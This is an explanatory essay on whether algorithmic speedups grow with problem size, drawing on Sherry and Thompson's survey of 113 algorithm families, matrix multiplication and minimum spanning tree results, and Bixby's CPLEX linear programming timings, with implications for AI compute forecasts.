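# Whether algorithmic progress depends on growing problem size

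## What it means for a speedup to depend on problem size

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, such as finding the shortest route between two towns. Algorithmic progress means finding procedures that reach the same answer in fewer steps, so the same computer finishes sooner. The best-known example of a very large gain is a 43,000-fold speedup in linear programming (finding the best plan under limits such as budgets and capacities). That figure comes from a single production-planning model, which according to *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988.

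A speedup figure means little without the size of the problem it was measured on. The same improvement can save years of computing on a large problem and nothing on a small one. This matters especially for AI forecasts, because many of them assume that algorithms improve at a steady yearly rate regardless of how computing power changes.

### Instances, size and difficulty

In computer science, a "problem" is a whole class of questions with the same form. For example, scheduling nurses is a problem, and drawing up next week's roster for one hospital ward is an instance of it. *Assessing the Effectiveness of (Parallel) Branch-and-bound Algorithms* (Maher, Ralphs and Shinano, 2021) describes a class of optimization problems as a family with a common structure, whose instances are each specified by particular input values. A solver is a program that handles any instance of one kind of problem.

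The size of an instance, written n, is the number of parts it has, such as items, variables, constraints or digits. Its difficulty is how long an older algorithm takes to solve it. Larger instances tend to be harder, but there are many exceptions. A computer can factor a 200-digit power of two almost instantly, while a 200-digit product of two large primes can take years of processor time.

A speedup is the old algorithm's running time divided by the new one's, on the same instance and the same machine. If the time falls from ten seconds to two, the speedup is 5. A speedup below 1 means the new algorithm is slower. The machine must be the same so that gains from faster chips aren't counted as gains from better algorithms. Even then, as Maher et al. point out, the measured time depends on the particular program and how it was compiled, so it isn't a measurement of the algorithm in the abstract.

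### A worked example

Counting an algorithm's steps, instead of timing it, shows how its work depends on problem size. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) gives the example of sorting a list of n filenames, which might take 0.5(n² + n) operations, or 500,500 for a thousand names. For large n, the n² term is much larger than the n term, so computer scientists drop the smaller term, along with the constant 0.5, and write O(n²). This is the asymptotic running time, which describes how the number of steps grows with n, ignoring constant multipliers. Under O(n²), doubling the length of a long list roughly quadruples the number of steps.

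Suppose an old method takes 0.5n² steps and a new one takes 10·n·log₂n. The logarithm log₂n is the number of times n can be halved before reaching 1. It grows very slowly, from about 10 when n is a thousand to about 20 when n is a million. The new method's multiplier is twenty times the old one's, which puts it at a disadvantage when n is small. A more modest improvement would be for a programmer to tidy up the old method so that it takes 0.1n² steps, a fivefold gain.

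| Size n | Old method, steps | New method, steps | Speedup of the new method | Speedup of the tidied old method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,000 | 6,644 | 0.75 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 500,000 | about 100,000 | 5 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 50 million | 1.3 million | 38 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 billion | 199 million | 2,500 | 5 |

The tidied program is five times faster than the original at every problem size, which is a constant-factor gain. The new method's gain is size-dependent. It runs at three quarters of the old method's speed at 100 items, breaks even at about 144, and is some 2,500 times faster at a million. Anyone who tested both only at 1,000 items would measure the same fivefold improvement for each.

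The measured speedup also depends on the reference algorithm, the older method to which the new one is compared. At a million items, the new method is only about 500 times faster than the tidied program.

Real cases can be just as extreme. For nearest-neighbor search, which finds the stored item closest to a given one, Sherry and Thompson calculate a 15-fold improvement at n = 100 and about a 4-million-fold improvement at n = 100 million. They assume that the old and new algorithms have the same constant multipliers, which is not always true. The methods that are fastest in theory for multiplying large grids of numbers, which descend from a 1990 algorithm by Coppersmith and Winograd, have constants so large that they break even only at sizes beyond any practical use, and Sherry and Thompson know of no working implementation.

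The notation can also hide gains. The old method and its tidied version are both O(n²), even though the tidied version is five times faster. For some hard problems, the notation could hide nearly all the progress. Branch-and-bound is a search that splits a problem into cases and discards those that cannot contain the best answer. Maher and colleagues observe that its variants all have the same or similar worst-case behavior, as far as theorists know. To compare them, researchers have to time them on test instances.

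### Three separate questions

Discussions of algorithmic progress often run together three questions:

- Does a given improvement save more on larger problems?
- Does progress continue when the problems stay the same size?
- Does finding improvements take ever larger problems, or ever more computing?

The new method in the table saves more on larger problems. Suppose that researchers discover it and then find nothing else for ten years. A company whose instances stay at a million items gets a 2,500-fold speedup once and makes no further progress. Another company starts with 100 items, and its data grows tenfold a year. Its speedups over the old method in successive years are 0.75, 5, 38, 300 and 2,500. Its managers could easily mistake this for a steady stream of new ideas, although only the data changed after the first year.

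The discovery also did not require a large computer. Someone could have derived the step counts with pencil and paper and checked them on a thousand items.

If programmers found a new fivefold speedup every year that applied equally to all problem sizes, progress at a fixed size would be very fast even though no single improvement favored large problems. Improvements that do favor large problems can also produce continuing progress at a fixed size. For example, a series of discoveries might lower the running time from n² to n^1.9, then to n^1.8, and so on. Each step would speed up a problem with a million items by a factor of 4 and one with a hundred items by a factor of 1.6.

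How a gain scales affects the resources needed to find it in one case. If a research group could test only 100 items and had no theory of how the new method scales, it would see a program 25% slower than the old one and discard it. How often this happens is an empirical question for each field. It is a real concern in AI, where theory seldom predicts how a method will scale, but *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also distinguishes how an advance scales from what is needed to find it. Its label "compute-dependent" refers to the amount of computing at which an advance delivers its main benefits, and such advances may often first turn up in smaller experiments.

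### Averaging over many instances

Published speedups are usually averaged over many instances, and the type of average matters. If a new solver is ten times faster than the old one on one instance and ten times slower on another, its speedups are 10 and 0.1, and their arithmetic mean is 5.05. The old solver's speedups over the new one are 0.1 and 10, which have the same mean, so each solver appears to be about five times faster than the other.

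The geometric mean removes the contradiction. It is the nth root of the product of n ratios, which here is exactly 1 in both directions. Fleming and Wallace recommend it in *How not to lie with statistics* for benchmark results expressed as ratios. However, it doesn't account for how long the whole batch takes. If the tenfold gain falls on a 1,000-second instance and the tenfold loss on a one-second instance, the total drops from 1,001 seconds to 110. The geometric mean is still 1, though few users would call the two solvers equal.

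Very easy instances can also distort averages, since a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 seconds counts as a tenfold loss even though the difference is negligible. Many benchmarks therefore use a shifted geometric mean, which adds a constant such as one second to every running time before averaging and subtracts it afterwards. *A parallel pull labelling algorithm for the resource constrained shortest path problem* (2025) uses this mean to report results on finding the cheapest route through a network under limits on resources such as time. The combined improvements gave a speedup of around 4 at every neighborhood size, the size parameter in those tests, which is close to a constant-factor gain. On the instance that benefited most, though, the speedup was 274.

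An average speedup still depends on the sizes of the instances in the test set. If a test set contains one instance each of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 items, the new method from the table has a geometric mean speedup of about 5. With instances of 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 items, the mean is about 41. Organizers who replace easy instances with bigger ones as a benchmark ages can therefore raise the measured speedup without any new algorithm.

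The choice of problems can also bias estimates of progress. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, warns that the problems people write about may be the ones that improved unusually fast, and trusts competitions more than retrospective surveys.

### From problem size to training compute

When a developer trains an AI model, the training compute takes the place of the problem size n. It isn't quite the same kind of quantity, because the developer chooses how much compute to use instead of being given n items with one right answer, and more compute produces a better model. Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that the training run uses.

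To compare methods, researchers need to hold the quality of the result fixed, just as sorting algorithms must all produce the same sorted list. For language models, the usual measure of quality is loss, which is lower when the model predicts the next piece of text better. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) notes that a power law often approximates well how loss falls with compute, provided that developers allocate their compute optimally. Such a fitted formula is called a scaling law. Its exponent determines how quickly loss falls as compute grows. With an exponent of 0.08, ten times more compute cuts the reducible part of the loss by about 17%. The rest of the loss remains however much compute is used, because text is never fully predictable.

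The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls one model more efficient than another if it reaches the same performance with less compute. The compute-equivalent gain measures this difference. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) used it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* to assess techniques that developers apply after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. They add the technique to a model trained with compute C, then estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to perform as well. The gain is C′/C, so a gain of 5 means the model without the technique needs five times the compute.

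A single number hides the same thing that a single speedup hides. Davidson and colleagues saw the difficulty: they mention that prompting a model to reason step by step typically helps bigger models more, and they leave open how the gains change with training compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, whose experiments suggest that the largest language-model gains grow with compute, replace the number with a function f(C):

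loss of the new method at compute C / f(C) = loss of the old method at compute C

Whatever the old method achieves with compute C, the new one achieves with C divided by f(C). If the old method needs 10²⁰ FLOP to reach some loss and the new one needs 2 × 10¹⁹, then f(10²⁰) = 5. The gain is a constant factor if f is the same for every C, as with the tidied program, and size-dependent if f rises with C. Papers on AI usually call the second kind scale-dependent. If the old method stops improving at some loss, no amount of compute lets it match the new one below that loss, so the gain there is undefined.

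Scaling laws show when the speedup f will rise. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* contrasts two kinds of improvement on a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute. One shifts the whole line to the left by the same distance. The other makes the line steeper, so the horizontal gap between old and new widens as compute grows. If loss follows a power law with an exponent of 0.06 for the old method and 0.08 for the new one, and both approach the same minimum loss, f grows as the fourth root of compute. A budget 10,000 times larger then makes f ten times larger. If the exponents are equal, f stays constant.

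### Why forecasters care

Many forecasts use "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) contains a typical calculation. Training compute rose roughly 10,000-fold between the language models GPT-2 and GPT-4, and a threefold efficiency gain each year for four years multiplies that by about 80. The threefold rate comes from work such as *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which estimates that the compute needed for a set level of performance has halved every eight to nine months since 2012. The calculation treats the factor of 80 as independent of the factor of 10,000, which implies that methods would have improved just as much if compute had not grown.

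When algorithmic gains depend on scale, the benefit of a better algorithm varies with the compute available. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two toy models, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. In the conventional model, capability is A × T. In the other, an extreme case of dependence on scale, capability is min(A, T) × T, so better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them. If T stays at 100 and A rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000, capability in the conventional model rises from 1,000 to 10,000 to 100,000. In the scale-dependent model, it rises from 1,000 to 10,000 and then stays there until compute increases.

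Slower growth in computing could also hold back algorithmic progress when the gains are the same at every scale, if finding them takes experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model this in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, algorithms multiply training compute by the same factor at every scale, but the growth of that factor depends on how much compute researchers use for experiments. If total research compute grows half as fast, so does the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete. Using OpenAI's spending projections, the model predicts that agents will complete month-long tasks four years later than the 2019–2025 trend implies. This result depends heavily on the premise that experiments, not researchers' labor, limit progress, a premise they call contestable.

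Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about their extreme case. Researchers may have found methods that favor large scale because compute was growing, which made such methods worth looking for. If compute stopped growing, people or AI systems might turn to methods that get more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Past gains that grew with compute would then be a poor guide to what researchers could find without that growth.

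## Textbook algorithms: a survey of 113 problems

In 2010, a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that in many areas, better algorithms had raised performance far more than faster processors had. Its evidence was the 43,000-fold speedup in linear programming, a single problem. Sherry and Thompson wanted to know whether algorithms for other problems had improved as much. They used 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers to trace the history of 113 problems, and calculated how fast the best algorithm for each had improved.

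Most of these algorithms improved more slowly than computer chips did on small instances, but many improved faster on very large ones. This pattern follows partly from how Sherry and Thompson counted improvements.

### How the survey measures progress

Sherry and Thompson looked at the courses of 20 leading computer science departments and picked 11 subfields, including cryptography, databases, robotics and bioinformatics. For each subfield they chose one textbook per decade since the 1960s, where one existed. They included a problem if a textbook author thought it important enough to discuss and at least one research paper addressed it. The second condition removed classroom exercises such as the Tower of Hanoi.

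Algorithms that solve the same problem form a family. The average family has eight members, and the family for sorting a list by comparing its items has 18. An algorithm counts as an improvement only if it lowers the family's worst-case asymptotic running time. The average family has had 1.44 improvements since its first algorithm.

The survey leaves out:

- algorithms that give approximate answers
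- programs that spread the same work over several processors
- savings in memory
- quantum algorithms
- any speedup that leaves the asymptotic running time unchanged

For each family, Sherry and Thompson choose a problem size n and calculate:

speedup = steps of the first algorithm at size n / steps of the latest algorithm at size n

yearly improvement = speedup^(1/t) − 1

Here t is the number of years in which someone could have improved the algorithm. The survey starts counting no earlier than 1940, so that the average doesn't include two thousand years of stagnation for a method from ancient Greece. It also drops constant multipliers and smaller terms.

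One of the families is the maximum subarray problem, which is finding the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest total. Ulf Grenander posed it in 1977 with a method that took n³ steps for a list of n numbers, and soon reduced this to n². Michael Shamos then reached n log n, and in 1982 Jay Kadane found a method that takes n steps. Going from n³ to n is a millionfold speedup for a list of 1,000 numbers and a trillionfold one for a list of a million. Spread over the 40 years from 1977 to 2017, that is 41% a year for the short list and almost 100% for the long one.

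However, all of this progress happened in the first five years. Any method has to read every number in the list, so nobody can improve on n steps except by a constant factor. A user whose lists stayed the same length would have gained nothing from asymptotic improvements after 1982, even though the average rate is equivalent to the program doubling in speed every year.

Sherry and Thompson compare these rates with hardware progress from 1978 to 2017, measured by SPECInt, a benchmark that times processors on ordinary programs. They apply the same hardware rate at every problem size. An earlier draft of the survey, *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, puts the hardware gain over this period at 50,000-fold, which is about 32% a year.

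### Results at three problem sizes

| Problem size n | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

The median family improves faster than chips only when n reaches about 1.06 trillion. A list of that length would take 8.5 terabytes at eight bytes per item. The earlier draft covered 128 families instead of 113. It had the same medians at the three sizes and a crossover at 1.23 trillion, so the exact choice of problems seems to matter little.

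Improvement rates differed greatly between families, which the medians don't show. Just under half of the families barely improved, even for problems with a billion items. Some of these problems may already have the best possible algorithm, and others may have attracted little research. But 14% of families improved by more than 1,000% a year.

The fastest-improving families started with exponential running times, where each extra item multiplies the work, and moved to polynomial ones such as n² or n³. One example is finding the cheapest order in which to multiply a chain of matrices (grids of numbers). A chain of ten matrices has 4,862 possible orders, and a chain of twenty has about 1.8 billion, so trying them all soon becomes impractical. A method that takes on the order of n³ steps needs about 1,000 for ten matrices and 8,000 for twenty. The gain therefore depends greatly on problem size,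 even among small instances.

Each row of the table holds problem size fixed, so the survey is evidence of progress at fixed size. At a thousand items, the median family improved by 6% a year, far less than chips did. But this is an average over decades, and most families improved in one or two jumps. These jumps became rarer after the 1970s, when researchers improved 34% of the families already known. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms had reached their theoretical limit, that the easier discoveries had run out, or that researchers had moved to approximate methods. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

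### Why the gains grow with size

The speedups for nearest-neighbor search, 15 at 100 items and about 4 million at 100 million, show where the pattern comes from. Each is n divided by log₂n, the speedup from replacing a search that checks every item with one that halves the candidates at each step. For 100 items, log₂n is about 6.6, so the speedup is about 15. For 100 million items, log₂n is about 26.6, so the speedup is about 3.8 million. These figures were calculated from formulas, not measured by timing programs.

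The same reasoning applies to every improvement in the survey. An algorithm counts only if its number of steps grows more slowly than its predecessors' did, so its advantage must eventually increase with n. Because this rule excludes speedups that are the same at every size, Sherry and Thompson could not have found that algorithmic improvements help small and large problems equally. They measured how many families have qualifying improvements and how large a problem has to be before the gains outpace hardware.

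Some improvements would pass the survey's test without ever making a noticeable difference. Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks records for classic problems, lists a recent OpenAI result that lowers the asymptotic running time of multiplying two n-digit numbers from n log n to n(log n)^(1 − 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵). If the constant factors are equal, this saves about six parts in 10⁵⁵ of the running time for numbers with a trillion digits.

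The survey can also miss large gains on small instances. If a family moves from one exponential running time to another, Sherry and Thompson record no improvement, because even the better algorithm is unusable at a thousand items. That makes sense for their three sizes, but people also solve smaller instances of such problems. In the traveling salesman problem, for example, the goal is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities. Trying every order of 20 cities takes about 20!, or 2.4 × 10¹⁸, steps. A method that stores and reuses the answers to smaller subproblems takes about 20² × 2²⁰, or 420 million. The second method is almost six billion times faster, but the survey would count this as no improvement. Such cases could be common, since 31% of the families started with exponential running times or worse.

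### Checking the constants

Ignoring constant factors would exaggerate progress if algorithms with better asymptotic running times usually had larger ones. Sherry and Thompson checked this by counting steps with the constants included. Only 11% of the papers reported such counts, so the researchers reconstructed others from pseudocode (published outlines of programs). For example, Counting Sort has four loops of n steps each, so they counted 4n steps instead of n.

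They managed this for the first and last algorithms in 65% of families. For inputs of a million items, including the constants barely changed the speedups. In families that went from exponential to polynomial time, the constants shrank by 28% on average.

This is good evidence that missing constants don't generally inflate the survey's figures for a million items. The evidence is weaker for the remaining 35% of families. Sherry and Thompson acknowledge that complicated algorithms may have both larger constants and step counts that are harder to reconstruct. They also ran the check only at a million items, but constants matter most on small instances, where the asymptotic gain is smaller. Step counts also differ from running times, since fetching a number from memory can take far longer than adding two numbers.

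The check also doesn't measure constant-factor progress. If a programmer rewrote Kadane's method to run four times faster, the new version wouldn't count as an improvement, because its running time would still be O(n). The survey therefore can't show whether the families that "barely improved" became much faster in practice.

### Matrix multiplication

The ordinary way to multiply two N×N matrices takes N³ multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes fewer. It splits each matrix into four blocks, then uses seven block multiplications instead of the ordinary eight, but 18 block additions instead of four. It multiplies the blocks the same way, splitting them further until they are single numbers.

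Each halving reduces the number of multiplications by a factor of 8/7. A matrix with 1,024 rows can be halved ten times, for a total reduction by a factor of (8/7)¹⁰, or about 4. A matrix with about a million rows can be halved twenty times, for a factor of about 14. For large N, the number of multiplications grows roughly as N^2.81 instead of N³.

The extra additions take up much of this gain. If N = 2ᵏ, the ordinary method takes 2 × 8ᵏ − 4ᵏ additions and multiplications in total, and Strassen's takes 7 × 7ᵏ − 6 × 4ᵏ. A programmer can reduce the overhead by switching to the ordinary method once the blocks are small, for example at 8 × 8. The table shows the resulting speedups, counted in arithmetic operations:

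| Rows | Entries per matrix | From the exponent alone | Counting all operations | Switching at 8 × 8 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | about 1 thousand | 1.9 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 1,024 | about 1 million | 3.8 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 1,048,576 | about 1 trillion | 14 | 4.1 | 7.4 |

Sherry and Thompson measure a matrix by its number of entries, so their "n = 1 million" corresponds to the middle row. The speedup there would be nearly fourfold based on the exponent alone, but it is between 1.1 and 2.0 based on the full count. From the middle row to the bottom one, the speedup rises by a factor of about 3.8 in every column. The constant reduces the speedup from Strassen's method at each of these sizes, but it barely affects how quickly the speedup grows.

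Later methods have much better exponents but much larger constants. The 1990 algorithm by Coppersmith and Winograd has an exponent of about 2.376. If constants are ignored, it is 74 times faster than the ordinary method for matrices with 1,000 rows. No user has received that gain, because the algorithm's huge constant makes it impractical at any realistic size.

Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that a paper by an internal OpenAI model, posted on November 24, 2026, claims that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. If so, further progress will have to come from smaller constants and other refinements. An exponent of 2.25 would give a 178-fold speedup at 1,000 rows if the constants were equal. If the new method's constant were a billion times larger, it would break even only at a trillion rows.

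### Minimum spanning trees

Suppose a company wants to connect a set of towns by cable as cheaply as possible, and knows the cost of each possible link. The cheapest set of links that connects every town is a minimum spanning tree. The towns are the n vertices of a graph, and the possible links are its m edges.

Any minimum spanning tree algorithm has to look at essentially all the edges, so the best possible running time is linear in the number of edges, O(m). For decades, researchers could achieve this only with algorithms that make random choices. In November 2026, *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) presented a linear-time algorithm that uses no randomness. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes finding one as having been a huge open problem. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that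 the three researchers credit the main ideas to an AI model, 6.2 Astra, and describe their own work as verifying, simplifying and clarifying the result.

The improvement in running time is tiny. The previous record, set by Bernard Chazelle in 2000, was O(m × α(m, n)), where α is the inverse Ackermann function. (Aaronson gives it in the simplified form n α(n).) The Ackermann function grows faster than any tower of exponents of fixed height, so its inverse grows very slowly. Cristian notes in *Can We Compute the Minimum Spanning Tree in Linear Time?* that α is at most 4 for any graph that could physically exist. If the constants were equal, removing the α factor would therefore save at most a factor of four. The gain formally depends on problem size, but at realistic sizes it is almost a constant factor.

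The gain over the best earlier algorithm may be less than fourfold. Pettie and Ramachandran (1999), in *An Optimal Minimum Spanning Tree Algorithm*, had already described a deterministic algorithm and proved that no other could beat it by more than a constant factor. They showed that its running time was proportional to the smallest number of comparisons between edge costs that any method needs, but they didn't know that number. Khanna and colleagues showed that it is linear in m, so the 1999 algorithm already ran in linear time.

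Constants matter more here than the change in the asymptotic formula. Zadeh (2026), in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*, reports that the first explicit version of the new linear bound, by Eriksson, guaranteed a solution within 944 comparisons per edge. Zadeh then reduced this to 5.824. The next table compares both with older methods, using formulas that Zadeh collects. It shows the guaranteed maximum number of comparisons per edge for graphs with five times as many edges as vertices. Kruskal's method sorts all the edges by cost and adds each one that doesn't close a loop. Prim's method grows one tree by repeatedly adding the cheapest edge that reaches a new vertex.

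| Edges | Kruskal with mergesort (1956) | Prim with an improved data structure (2012) | Eriksson (2026) | Zadeh (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 9.0 | 4.7 | 944 | 5.8 |
| 1 million | 19.0 | 7.7 | 944 | 5.8 |
| 1 billion | 28.9 | 10.7 | 944 | 5.8 |

Eriksson's guarantee would beat Kruskal's only on graphs with more than about 10²⁸⁴ edges, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Zadeh's guarantee beats Kruskal's from about 108 edges and the 2012 version of Prim's method from about 14,000. Reducing the constant from 944 to 5.824 improves the guarantee 162-fold. Under Sherry and Thompson's rules, this constant-factor gain would not count as an improvement, but removing α would.

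These are counts of comparisons, not running times. Zadeh doesn't count any other computation, including unlimited time to study the layout of the graph before looking at any edge weights. A program that followed this procedure could be much slower than Kruskal's algorithm while making fewer comparisons.

Zadeh also proves that on some graphs every deterministic algorithm needs more than 1.641 comparisons per edge, so the worst-case guarantee can improve by at most another factor of 3.55, however large the graph.

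## Linear programming

Sherry and Thompson worked out speedups by counting steps. In linear programming, researchers have timed old and new solvers on the same instances, so their results include the constant factors. The 43,000-fold speedup comes from these timings, but it was unusual. The average gain between 1988 and 2004 was about 3,300-fold. Between 1997 and 2001 it was only 2.3-fold, although instances with more than 500,000 constraints gained over 20-fold.

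### A small example

A linear program is the problem of finding the best plan when the goal and the limits are all sums in which each quantity counts in fixed proportion. Suppose a workshop uses three machines to make three products, in amounts x₁, x₂ and x₃. The numbers below come from a teaching example in *Solving Linear and Integer Programs* by Robert Bixby, who co-founded the company behind CPLEX, a leading commercial solver, and later worked at its competitor Gurobi.

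- Maximize the profit: 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃
- Hours on machine A: x₁ + x₃ ≤ 8
- Hours on machine B: x₁ + x₂ ≤ 7
- Hours on machine C: x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 12
- No amount can be negative.

Each plan is a point in three-dimensional space, and the limits enclose a solid with flat faces and eight corners. If a linear program of this kind has a best plan, at least one best plan lies at a corner. Here the corner (2, 5, 6) earns 28. A solver could check all eight corners, but a 50-dimensional cube has about 10¹⁵ corners.

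Adding twice the limit for machine A to the limit for machine C proves that no plan earns more than 28. The sum is 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ ≤ 28, and its left side is the profit. The multipliers 2, 0 and 1 work as hourly prices for the three machines. Finding the best prices is also a linear program, called the dual of the original.

### The simplex method

George Dantzig invented the simplex method in 1947. Its original form, the primal simplex method, walks from corner to corner:

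1. Start at any corner that respects all the limits.
2. Find an edge along which profit rises. If there is none, stop.
3. Follow the edge until another limit blocks the way, which happens at a new corner.
4. Repeat from step 2.

In the workshop example, the walk can start at (0, 0, 0), where nothing is made. Making more of the first product raises profit until machine B has no time left, at (7, 0, 0) with a profit of 21. Adding one unit of the third product uses up machine A's time and raises profit to 23, at (7, 0, 1). The last move replaces some of the first product with more of the other two and reaches (2, 5, 6).

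The dual simplex method, which Lemke proposed in 1954, starts with a plan that breaks some limits but earns at least as much as the best plan within them, and then repairs the violations. In the workshop example, it could start at (0, 7, 8), which earns 30 but needs 14 hours on machine C when only 12 are available. One step repairs this by moving to (2, 5, 6).

Both versions can stall at a degenerate corner, where more limits meet than are needed to define it. The solver may then take many steps without leaving the corner.

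### Interior-point methods

Interior-point methods, also called barrier methods, travel through the inside of the solid. Narendra Karmarkar published the first practical one in 1984. Modern versions work roughly like this:

1. Start with positive amounts of every product and spare time on every machine.
2. Add μ × (the sum of the logarithms of all these amounts and spare hours) to the profit. This term falls without limit as any of them approaches zero, so it keeps the plan away from the walls.
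3. Move toward the plan that maximizes the combined total, by solving a system of linear equations.
4. Reduce μ and repeat until its effect is negligible.

A barrier method need not finish at a corner. In the workshop, the corners (2, 5, 6) and (0, 6, 8) both earn 28, as does every plan on the edge between them. The method would end partway along that edge, near (0.9, 5.6, 7.1). Solvers usually add a step called crossover, which uses simplex-style moves to reach a corner. Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, explains that crossover makes up for numerical difficulties in barrier methods. Crossover also supplies the corner that a solver needs as a starting point when it then requires whole-number answers.

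### Why the fastest method varies

A barrier method takes far fewer steps than the simplex method, but each step requires more computation. In a 1989 project on scheduling airline crews, the number of barrier steps rose only from 9 to 31 as the number of variables in successive runs grew from 1,688 to 45,083 (Bixby, 2022, *Linear Programming*).

The time and memory needed for a barrier step depend heavily on sparsity, the share of coefficients that are zero. Most large models (the field's word for instances) are very sparse, because each constraint involves only a few variables. In one airline model with 4,420 constraints and 6,711 variables, only 0.34% of the coefficients are nonzero. Solvers store and process only these nonzeros. But when a barrier method solves its equations, eliminating one unknown creates links between others, which turns zeros into nonzeros. On some models this fills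 the computer's memory. The simplex method is less likely to run out of memory because it works with a smaller system of equations.

Bixby's timings of two airline models show how much the ranking can change:

| Method | Crew scheduling: 837 constraints, 1.3 million variables | Fleet assignment: 4,420 constraints, 6,711 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Primal simplex | 93 seconds | 27,765 seconds |
| Dual simplex | 416 seconds | 273 seconds |
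| Barrier | 26 seconds | 1,400 seconds |

The two columns come from different decades and computers, so only times in the same column are comparable. Dual simplex is the slowest method on the crew model and the fastest on the fleet model.

The fleet model had a reputation in the 1980s for being unsolvable. An early version of CPLEX ran on a Cray supercomputer for seven hours without finding a plan that met the limits. The developers suspected degeneracy and tried the dual simplex method, which did better. They then had it choose its next edge by a new rule, called steepest edge, which compares edges by the improvement per unit of distance traveled. Dual simplex took 2,440 seconds with a simpler rule and 273 seconds with steepest edge.

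The drop from 27,765 seconds to 273 is a 100-fold speedup on a model with only a few thousand constraints, so large gains in linear programming don't always need large models. However, the developers worked on this model because it was so hard, and an ordinary model of the same size would probably have sped up much less.

In the crew-scheduling project, the size of the problem led to a new method. The full model had almost 12.8 million variables, too many for the general solvers of 1989, so the team developed "sifting". This method solves the model with a small subset of the variables, uses the resulting prices to find omitted variables that would improve the plan, adds them and solves again. Sifting took 247 seconds on a Cray. The project also produced the first really fast crossover.

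In Bixby's tests in the early 2000s, dual simplex was on average 2.7 times faster than primal simplex on models with at least 50,000 constraints, but only 1.06 times faster than barrier. By 2012, Bixby reported that barrier was increasingly the fastest method on large models. New chips had more processor cores instead of much faster ones. Barrier methods can divide their work among cores, but attempts to do this with the simplex method had essentially failed.

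### The 43,000-fold speedup

On November 13, 2002, Bixby set the 1988 version of CPLEX to work on a production-planning model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. The slides for talks in Berlin, Dagstuhl and Amsterdam over the following weeks recorded how many days it had been running. It finished after 29.8 days. Bixby compared this with later versions on the same computer, a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4:

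| Version of CPLEX | Running time | Speedup since 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 29.8 days | 1 |
| 1997 | 1.5 hours | 480 |
| 2002 | 86.7 seconds | 29,700 |
| 2003 | 59.1 seconds | 43,500 |

This is equivalent to the solver doubling in speed every year for 15 years, with no help from faster chips.

The figure became famous through *Designing a Digital Future*, the 2010 report by the US president's science advisers. The report credits the example to Martin Grötschel, an optimization expert in Berlin, who also attributed a factor of 1,000 to faster processors. Together, the two factors cut the solving time about 43-million-fold, from 82 years in 1988 to about a minute in 2003.

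The 82-year figure is an extrapolation. It matches Bixby's 29.8 days multiplied by 1,000 to allow for a slower computer, which gives 81.6 years. The hardware factor is uncertain. Bixby put the improvement in machines between 1988 and 2004 at 1,600-fold, which would turn 29.8 days into about 130 years. The 43,000 factor doesn't depend on this estimate, because both runs used the same computer.

The Atlantic Council's *a world run on algorithms* (2013) repeated the 43,000-fold figure from the advisers' report and credited such improvements with powering the age of big data.

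The model was probably atypical, partly because of its size. In a list of 82 larger models from Bixby's test collection, only 11 have more constraints. In the mid-1980s, a model with about a hundredth as many constraints seemed unsolvable.

Another problem is that Bixby chose the model after the progress had happened. By November 2002, the latest CPLEX could already solve it in about a minute and a half. A model that the new solver still could not solve would have had no finishing time to report, so it could not have been the example. Choosing a model that people wanted to solve in 2002 also favors the methods of 2002. A planner in 1988 would have built a much smaller model, and the speedup on that model would better measure progress at fixed size.

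### Average gains

Bixby's broader estimate for 1988 to 2004 is a 3,300-fold speedup, about a thirteenth of the famous figure. No single test covered the whole period, so Bixby multiplied together the results of several. In the largest test, Bixby ran two methods on each of 680 real models, with a four-day limit per run, and took the geometric mean of the ratios.

This estimate has biases in both directions. The time limit can hide very large gains. If a run that reached the limit counted as four days, the production-planning model would have contributed a speedup of about 5,800 instead of 43,500. The choice of methods can exaggerate gains, because Bixby compared the old primal simplex method with whichever of primal, dual and barrier was fastest on each model. A user doesn't know in advance which will be fastest, and would have to guess or run all three. Bixby acknowledges that people can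 dispute this choice.

The clearest evidence that gains depended on problem size comes from a narrower comparison. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022) cites Bixby's finding that the geometric mean speedup from 1997 to 2001 was 2.3 across 677 models, but more than 20 for models with over 500,000 constraints.

| Models, 1997–2001 | Speedup | Equivalent yearly improvement |
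|---|---|---|
| All 677 | 2.3 | 23% |
| More than 500,000 constraints | over 20 | over 110% |

The 2002 version solved the production-planning model, which has about 400,000 constraints, 62 times faster than the 1997 version did. Most users saw a much smaller speedup between those versions.

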